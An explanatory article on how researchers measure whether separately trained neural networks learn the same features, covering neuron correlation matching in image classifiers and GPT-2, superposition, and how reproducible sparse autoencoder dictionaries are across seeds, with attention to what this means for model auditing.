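# Measuring whether different neural networks learn the same features and representations

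## What it means for two networks to share features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Two networks trained separately on the same data therefore end up with different weights, even if they do the task equally well. Researchers have asked since at least 2015 whether such networks still represent the same things internally. Some of their measures pair up single units, others compare whole layers, and a few connect part of one network to part of another.

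Whether two networks share features matters in practice to people who audit AI models. Working out what goes on inside a large model takes a lot of labour and computing time, and developers replace their models often. If a deception detector built on one model also works on its successor, auditors don't have to start again with each new model.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A network's neurons sit in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, and usually passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

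A layer of two neurons might have activations (5, 0) for a photo of a cat, (0, 5) for a photo of a car, and (5, 5) for a photo with both. Stacked as rows, these pairs form the layer's representation matrix, which here is three by two. In general, the matrix has n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per neuron. Most similarity measures start from two such matrices, one from each network, computed on the same inputs.

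A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the toy layer, each feature has its own neuron: "cat" has the first and "car" the second. Features in real networks rarely have their own neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It therefore defines a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which activity along a feature must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it, so that changing the activity changes the model's behaviour. A correlation between two networks' activations bears only on the first of these requirements.

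Neurons may have several meanings because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, pointing at the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If the first feature points along (1, 0) and the second along (0.31, 0.95), an input containing only the second, at strength 2, gives (0.62, 1.90), so someone reading only the first coordinate would think the first feature was slightly present. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since neurons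 can acquire several meanings for other reasons.

Elhage and colleagues also looked for a general definition of a feature, and leaned towards "a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to". They admitted that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a more serious problem when comparing networks, because the definition assumes that large networks learn the same features, which is what the comparison was meant to establish.

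A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a common tool for pulling the mixtures apart. It is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. For an activation vector x it computes z = σ(Wx + b), a long list of numbers that are mostly zero (σ is a function like ReLU), and then a reconstruction x̂ = W′z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z weighted by λ, penalises using many entries at once. Each entry is called a latent. It has an encoder vector, a row of W, which detects it, and a decoder vector, a column of W′, which writes it back. Given the pentagon's (0.62, 1.90), a five-latent SAE should ideally switch on one latent, at about 2, with the decoder vector (0.31, 0.95). Real dictionaries are much bigger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, Lan, Torr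 and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs with 16,384 latents on layers of 2,304 dimensions. Since the SAE itself has to learn its dictionary, the latents are an estimate of the network's features, and they depend on how the SAE's own training went.

### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues' universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal. They had mainly found two kinds of low-level detector in several image classifiers, one for curves and one for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They also recognized that any measure based on correlation can mistake different features for the same one, since a fur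 detector and a dog-body detector would be active on many of the same photos.

If the claim were completely true, they wrote, researchers could compile a kind of "periodic table" of features for reference. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) introduced the distinction between strong and weak universality. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share common principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

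Their test used a task whose possible features are known from mathematics. A small network receives two ways of reordering five objects and has to output the reordering that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, and several known ways to turn each of them into a matrix so that multiplying the matrices gives the right answer. The networks learned such matrices, but which kinds they learned varied over 50 random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights), even though the architecture and training data stayed the same. Most networks used two kinds, typically a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional one, but some used others or used more, and one six-dimensional kind never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concluded that working out how a single network does a task is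 not enough to understand how networks in general do it.

The positive half of that conclusion is now in doubt. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, so the common principle may have been the wrong one. The finding that networks vary between seeds probably holds either way, since the variation is visible in their outputs and input embeddings.

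Papers use "strong universality" in different senses. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it for the idea that systems converge on one representation of the world whatever their data and architecture. This is a much bolder claim than that of Chughtai and colleagues, so evidence against it may not count against theirs. Barez and colleagues use something close to the original definitions and find the weak form better supported. They note that the case for the strong form usually relies on similarity scores that recent studies have found to be fragile.

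### Four levels of agreement

Two labels are too few for most results. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels at which networks can agree, each of them a matter of degree:

- functional: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same predictions for the next word
- algorithmic: they get there by the same steps, as when every network trained to sort strings uses the same sorting method
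- representational: their activations contain the same information, for example each word's absolute position in the text
- implementation: individual components do the same job, for example a neuron in each network that responds to French

Two networks can agree on one level and differ on the next. The usual example used to be modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by, say, 59. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks computing this same function used different algorithms. The two kinds of network they studied most closely both placed the numbers around a circle. "Clock" networks then added the two numbers' angles, while "Pizza" networks averaged the two points and checked which slice of the disc the average fell in.

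That example no longer works. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For groups of neurons tuned to the same frequency, they computed the principal components, the perpendicular directions that carry the most variance. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network, two components carried more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same flat disc.

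They did find a real difference one level down. A plain network that receives a and b side by side, instead of already summed, forms a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with four components carrying about a quarter of the variance each. Writing θa and θb for the two angles, the disc stores two numbers,

(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

and the torus stores the four terms separately. Both kinds of network add correctly. McCracken and colleagues argue that they also share one abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several coarse remainders. But swapping a and b leaves a point on the disc exactly where it was. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations, could therefore detect "the first number is 7" on the torus and could never do so on the disc. Function and algorithm match, and the probe still fails to carry over.

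Comparing networks at the algorithmic level is also difficult because a single network may not have just one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then searched it exhaustively for two candidate algorithms. Both got a perfect score on the field's causal test, each in several places in the network.

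### Universal across what?

Whether a feature is universal depends on what changes between the networks. Gurnee and colleagues list changes to the model (seed, size, architecture), the data (amount, order, content) and the training (loss function, optimiser, fine-tuning). They varied little besides the seed, which they assumed was the smallest of these changes, to get a rough bound on how much similarity to expect from bigger ones. Even so, only 1–5% of neurons passed their threshold for universality.

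If a feature doesn't reappear when a network is retrained with a different seed, there is little reason to expect it in a different architecture, but a feature that does reappear may still be missing when the architecture or training data changes. Fine-tuning a copy of a model is arguably a smaller change than using a new seed, but the copy starts from the original's trained weights, so the two networks are not trained separately.

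*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that models of different sizes tend to use the same algorithms, carried out by the same types of component, though larger models have larger circuits. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) cites work suggesting that universality occurs only in certain types of model, and robust models are one proposed type.

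### Which differences a measure should ignore

The obvious comparison, neuron 1 with neuron 1, is useless, because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swap the two neurons of the toy layer, swap the matching weights in the next layer, and the network computes exactly what it did before. A sensible score should come out the same after the swap, or in the jargon, it should be invariant to it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six groups of changes that measures commonly ignore. Shifts and uniform rescalings are the less contentious ones. Most of the argument is about three others, each of which contains the one before:

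- permutations, which reorder the columns of the representation matrix R
- rotations, which replace R by RQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix (strictly these are orthogonal transformations, and they include reflections)
- invertible linear maps, which replace R by RA for any square matrix A that has an inverse, so that stretching and shearing count as well

The table shows the toy layer after a rotation and, separately, after a linear map. The rotation sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and the linear map sends (x, y) to (x, x + y).

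| Photo | Original | Permuted | Rotated | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (3, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Car | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Both | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | (5, 10) |
| Distance from cat to car | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 5 |

Permutations and rotations preserve every distance between photos, but the linear map does not. The cat and car photos were the most distant pair, and now the car and "both" photos are. The map still loses no information, since subtracting the first number from the second recovers "car".

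The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so if R becomes RA, putting A⁻¹ in front of those weights cancels the change. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think a similarity score should not ignore so many differences. Training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps treats these directions the same as low-variance ones. The paper also proves that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a score is the same for every full-rank representation. For example, with only the cat and car photos, the toy layer's matrix is two by two. Some linear map turns any invertible two-by-two matrix into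 any other, so all such layers would score as identical. Kornblith and colleagues recommend ignoring only rotations and uniform rescaling.

Whether a rotation is harmless depends on where in the network the activations come from. The rotated column contains −4 and −1, which a ReLU layer can never output. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes of such a layer a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its layers read from and add to, has no privileged basis, and the surrounding weights can be adjusted to cancel a rotation there. So it seems right to ignore only permutations when comparing neurons, and to ignore rotations as well when comparing residual streams.

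Whether strong universality holds can depend on how we define "the same features". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, proposes that two seeds learn the same features if we allow some rotation to line up their directions, but different features if we don't. It predicts that, after this rotation, tools built on activations, such as probes and SAEs, will transfer better than tools built on weights. But a rotation in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m's residual stream has 130,816 free parameters, enough to produce much of a match by coincidence if there are few inputs, so a match should count only on inputs that weren't used to find the rotation.

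## Matching neurons by activation correlation

A measure that ignores the order of the neurons has to work out which neuron in one network corresponds to which neuron in the other. The usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs and look for neurons that are active at the same times. For neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second, with activations a and b, this means computing the Pearson correlation

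r(i, j) = mean[(a − ā)(b − b̄)] / (s_a s_b)

where ā and b̄ are the neurons' average activations over all the inputs and s_a and s_b are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if one neuron's activation always rises and falls in exact proportion to the other's, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten makes no difference to it. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a separate input.

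Suppose each network has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching pairs each neuron in the first network with its most correlated partner, even if that partner is already taken. A and B are both matched to X, and C is matched to Y, giving an average correlation of 0.8. One-to-one matching uses each partner only once and maximises the total correlation, which the Hungarian algorithm can do without trying every possible pairing. A keeps X and C keeps Y, but B is matched to Z at 0.2, so the average falls to 0.6. Semi-matching also depends on which network comes first, since Z's best match is B, at only 0.2.

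One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla, 2023) removed this restriction by letting a neuron divide its matching weight among several neurons in the other layer.

### Early results on image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried both kinds of matching on four image classifiers. All four had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and differed from each other only in their random seeds. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues compared each layer only with the same layer in another network.

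Some neurons had counterparts with correlations near 1, while the worst-matched neurons in the first layer only reached about 0.3. In that layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

For many neurons, both kinds of matching gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that this happens when networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated neuron, like B in the table.

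Correlation only picks up linear relationships, so they also matched neurons by mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer did not change.

A neuron without a partner might still correspond to a small group of neurons. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each target almost as well as the whole layer did. In the first layer, the average was 4.7 neurons, and the predictions lost somewhat more accuracy. In the three deeper layers, even predictions made without the penalty were poor, and they couldn't explain why. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but divide them among individual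 neurons differently.

### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues brought the method to language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds, ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile (a large public collection of text), and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in each of the other four, in all layers. They then subtracted a baseline. For neuron i, the excess correlation is

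excess(i) = average over the other models of [best r with a real neuron − best r with a column of a rotated layer]

Each rotated layer is the original layer's activations multiplied by a random matrix, which is approximately a random rotation. Each new column mixes all the neurons in the original layer.

This baseline removes the correlation a neuron could have with arbitrary directions in the other network. For example, if many neurons are more active at the start of a document, then so are many of the mixtures, and a neuron with the same pattern will match them quite well. The baseline also offsets some of the advantage of picking the best of nearly 100,000 candidates, because there are just as many rotated columns to pick from. The remaining agreement depends on the neurons themselves, and we'd expect to find it if the neuron axes are a privileged basis. Matching coordinates shouldn't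 work where there is no such basis, and it doesn't seem to. *SharedSAE* (2026), which also correlates SAE latents, matched single dimensions of the residual stream across different models and got a median best correlation of only 0.14, ignoring sign.

The rotated layer still comes from a network trained on the same data, so it is not strictly a null baseline. It may also be too easy to beat for some neurons. A mixture of thousands of neurons tends to have a bell-shaped distribution of activations, so it can't closely match a neuron that is inactive on almost all tokens and very active on a few, whereas another neuron of that type can. Most of the neurons identified as universal were of that type.

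In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. This is 1.27%, although Gurnee and colleagues also give the figure as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A GPT-2 medium neuron that matched well in one seed usually matched well in the others. For neurons with an excess above 0.5, the best correlation in the most similar model was on average about 0.1 higher than in the least similar model. Matched neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

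Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind was active only on one word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, there was a neuron that was most active on the letter by itself and less active on tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada. So the method is a good way to find interpretable neurons, even though it finds no counterpart for about 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium.

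### Where to put the cutoff

That 99% depends on the cutoff of 0.5. If a neuron's best correlations in the four other models are 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, they average 0.7875. With baselines that average 0.30, its excess is 0.4875, so it doesn't count as universal. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.60 in every model and a baseline of 0.05 has an excess of 0.55 and does count, although all of its matches are weaker. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no principled threshold".

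Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much the choice matters. They studied five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens, and counted universal neurons at three cutoffs:

| Training steps | Cutoff 0.4 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

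Moving the cutoff by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the count. Nandan and colleagues also calculated the excess separately for each pair of models instead of averaging it over four models. If the baseline in the example above is 0.30 for every model, the four excesses are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. Only the last is above 0.5, so the neuron is universal with respect to one model but not the other three. A percentage of universal neurons therefore means little unless readers have the cutoff and the averaging rule to interpret it.

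### Training, ablation and scale

At every cutoff, most of the universal neurons were already present after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, and the number then grew slowly. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to over 90% in the last two layers.

Nandan and colleagues then tested whether the universal neurons matter by ablating them (setting their outputs to zero). This raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) and changed its predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Ablating non-universal neurons had very little effect.

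The comparison is hard to interpret, though. The paper describes the control as ablating all the non-universal neurons. These make up about 95% of the total, so it would be very surprising if removing them all barely changed the model. The control set was presumably much smaller, but the paper doesn't make its size clear. Weight size is also a confounder. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights, and removing such neurons should do more damage whether or not other networks share them. A fairer control would match the universal neurons in number, layer and weight size.

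Gurnee and colleagues left open whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. They found that 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small and about 1.2% in GPT-2 medium, which suggests they might, but Pythia-160M also had a lower percentage than GPT-2 small despite being close to it in size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of about the same size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). Because these families split text into tokens differently, they cut the text only where both tokenizers did and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.

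They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match in the whole network. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million (about the range they covered) would multiply the number of shared neurons by ten and cut the shared fraction to a fifth of its earlier value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, as did trained networks when their inputs were misaligned. The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so the counts aren't comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, but it is fairly clear that the shared fraction falls as networks grow.

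Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by superposition. They assume that a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), with β above 1, and that a network of N neurons has limited capacity to keep features separate. The best use of that capacity gives each of roughly the top N^(1/β) features its own dedicated neuron. These neurons have matches in other networks, while each network mixes the remaining features in its own way. Since β is a free parameter, the theory can fit any exponent below 1, so the fit alone is weak evidence for it. A better test is its prediction that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, and the measurements support this. In Pythia-6.9B, one shared neuron picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but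 had no counterpart in other networks scored 0.09.

### Shared triggers and shared effects

All these studies match neurons by what activates them, not by how they affect the rest of the network. A neuron in a transformer multiplies its activation by a vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream, but the correlation uses only the activation. If we copied a network and flipped the sign of one neuron's output weights in the copy, the neuron's activation on any given text would not change. Its correlation with the original would be exactly 1, but its effect would be the opposite. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) draws a similar distinction between "upstream" similarity, based on how units' activities vary together across inputs, and similarity in what units contribute downstream.

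Real networks have neurons that could cause this confusion. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons' output weights and found "prediction" neurons, which raise the probability of a set of tokens such as years, and "suppression" neurons, which lower it. Suppression neurons were much more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress, perhaps because they temper predictions that are plausible but uncertain. A year-predicting neuron and a year-suppressing neuron are therefore likely to be active on much of the same text, and matching by correlation could easily pair them.

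SAE latents in the Gemma 2 models provide more direct evidence. Steering a model means changing its activations as it runs to push its output towards a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave each latent one score for how well its associated tokens matched the text that activated it, and another for how well those tokens matched its effect on the model's output. Latents with high effect scores were much better for steering, while those with high activation scores were relatively ineffective, even if they looked relevant to the concept. If what activates a feature is a poor guide to its effect within one model, it is unlikely to be a better guide when comparing features across two models.

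If networks share a vocabulary, their neurons can also be compared by which output tokens they promote or suppress. Gurnee and colleagues did this for whole layers and found a very consistent pattern in all five seeds: prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This shows that the seeds have similar proportions of each type, but not that matched neurons do the same job. Testing that would require ablating both neurons in a matched pair and checking whether the two networks' outputs change in the same way. The ablations by Nandan and colleagues don't test this either, because they compare universal neurons with other neurons in the same model.

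An auditor who only wants to detect that a model is processing a certain kind of text needs matched neurons to respond to the same inputs. To switch off a behaviour in a new model, the auditor also needs those neurons to have the same effects.

### Chance matches and rare neurons

Picking the best of many candidates inflates a correlation. If two neurons are unrelated, their correlation over n independent inputs has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the highest of 98,304 such correlations will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above zero. With 1,000 inputs this comes to 0.14. With 100 million it is less than 0.001, so for ordinary neurons in the large studies this kind of luck hardly matters. (Shuffling the inputs of one network is a direct way to measure it, and permutation tests for whole-layer scores use the same idea.)

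The choice of sample matters a great deal for rare neurons, since their correlations depend on a handful of tokens. Suppose two neurons are either on or off, and each is on for one token in a million. In a sample of 5 million tokens, each is on about five times. If three of those five tokens are the same for both neurons, the correlation is 0.6. With two shared tokens it is 0.4, and with four it is 0.8, so a single token can decide whether the pair passes the threshold for a match. A neuron for something that never appears in the sample can't be matched at all. This is a problem for auditing, where the features of most interest may be ones that ordinary web text seldom activates.

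Two neurons can also correlate highly because they respond to the same common feature, even if they respond to different rare ones. Suppose a neuron in one network is on for medical text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and for chess, which makes up 0.01%. A neuron in the other network is on for the same medical text and for Latin, which also makes up 0.01%. Their correlation is 0.99, but an auditor who trusted the match and used the second neuron to detect chess would detect Latin instead. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates among the universal neurons within single networks, but very few of these were duplicates in their weights. One possible explanation they offered is that such neurons respond to the same common features but different rare ones.

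### Shared features without shared neurons

A low count is just as easy to misread, because superposition can lower the correlation between neurons that share a feature. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) worked out this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and its best partner in the other carries an equal mixture of n features including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, assuming the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. With three features, the correlation is about 0.58. Subtracting a baseline of 0.1 leaves 0.48, so the neuron misses the cutoff of 0.5 even though both networks represent the feature.

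Longon and colleagues tested this on tiny networks trained to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, where the weights show exactly which features each neuron carries. Pairs of networks with different seeds shared many features, and with 32 neurons both networks represented nearly all 64. Even so, when neurons were matched by the mix of shared features they carried, almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5.

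Whole-layer scores have the same weakness. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) proved that if two networks randomly and independently mix the same n features into m neurons, with m much smaller than n, two common scores are about m/n, which can be close to zero. In the paper's simulations, a pair of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly. Such mixing is close to a worst case, however, and networks trained on the same data may well mix their features in similar ways.

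So the 1–5% of universal neurons in GPT-2 is best read as a count of features that reliably have a dedicated, or nearly dedicated, neuron. It is weak evidence of how many features the networks share in total, and Dravid and colleagues likewise warn against treating their shared neurons as a complete account of shared computation.

If superposition is the problem, separating the features before matching should raise the scores. Longon and colleagues tested this with SAEs on pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. Matching SAE latents instead of neurons raised the scores at both depths they tested in a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network, but lowered them in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the features in that layer may already have been fairly separate, so the SAEs mostly added errors. They also acknowledge that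 the increases might have another cause, because an SAE can construct new representations as well as recover the network's own.

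## Whether one network gives the same dictionary features twice

Matching SAE latents instead of neurons adds a second source of randomness, because the dictionary an SAE learns depends on the SAE's own seed as well as the network's. Suppose an SAE trained on one network shares 40% of its latents with an SAE trained on another. If two SAEs trained on the first network also share only 40%, the unmatched 60% is no evidence that the networks' features differ. So we first need to know how well two dictionaries of the same network agree.

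### Two matchings and a cutoff

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one block of neurons in the middle of the model, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Every SAE got the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The TopK SAEs they used keep the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so the loss doesn't need the standard version's L1 penalty (λ‖z‖₁).

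Latents have no natural order, just like neurons, but each latent has two vectors that can serve for matching. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. Both times it maximised the total cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if

- both matchings gave it the same partner, and
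- both cosines were at least 0.7.

Comparing the weights of two SAEs trained on the same network doesn't require running any inputs. The comparison only makes sense because both SAEs work in the same activation space, which two different networks don't share.

The 0.7 cutoff is empirical. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, explained in an earlier blog post that this cutoff excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree. Chance matches aren't a concern at this level, because the best cosine between one vector and 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.15.

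By this rule the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The blog post gives 53% for what looks like the same set-up, so the number may be sensitive to training details. Most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar, with few in between. Letting several latents share a partner hardly changed the result, so requiring one-to-one matches doesn't explain why so many latents were unshared.

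Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, two 131,000-latent SAEs shared only 30% of their latents.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the network represents such citations.

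### What makes dictionaries agree more

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as k increases, and rises with longer training. It also depends on the activation function: their ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 overlapped more than their TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues and Braun and colleagues had earlier found more than 90% of latents shared between SAEs trained on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries, and ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

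In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. That is well above 42%, but they matched latents without using the encoder, and the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

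They also compared several types of SAE on the same layer. (In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold for becoming active.)

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
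| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs have almost no unstable latents, but they reconstruct the activations less well than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached the opposite conclusion about ReLU and TopK. They compared seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found that TopK and a close variant were the most consistent. Their score is the average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching, which was about 0.80 for TopK. The ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that matched poorly and lowered their average. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave each type its highest score. Including rarely active latents in the average and picking settings this way could both contribute to the disagreement. Choi,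 Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, complain that studies of consistency differ so much in dictionary size, sparsity and training that their results are hard to compare, and this disagreement seems to be an example.

Researchers disagree less about rare latents, which tend to match less well. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents tend to lack counterparts, although some quite frequent ones do too.

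Training on more data increases the share of latents that two SAEs have in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once. For ReLU it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. Reconstruction needed far less data to come close to the reference, so a good reconstruction score is no reason to expect the same latents from another run. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of that between random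 dictionaries.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable fraction fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Penalising large weights also raises the shared fraction, but partly because many latents die and are no longer counted. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the sum of squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents still alive after training, the fraction shared over three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents had died. In one configuration, 1,699 of 16,384 were left, so 35% is about 600 shared latents, compared with at most about 330 before. The number of shared latents therefore rose, but by much less than the seventeenfold increase in the shared fraction. Jedryszek and Crook suspect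 that the penalty mostly works by selecting a smaller dictionary.

### A shared starting point

Agreement between SAEs can also come from their starting weights. If two SAEs of the same size start from the same random numbers, latent 500 begins with the same vectors in both. Training may preserve some of this resemblance, so the two latents can match even if nothing in the network caused it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had good results using these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

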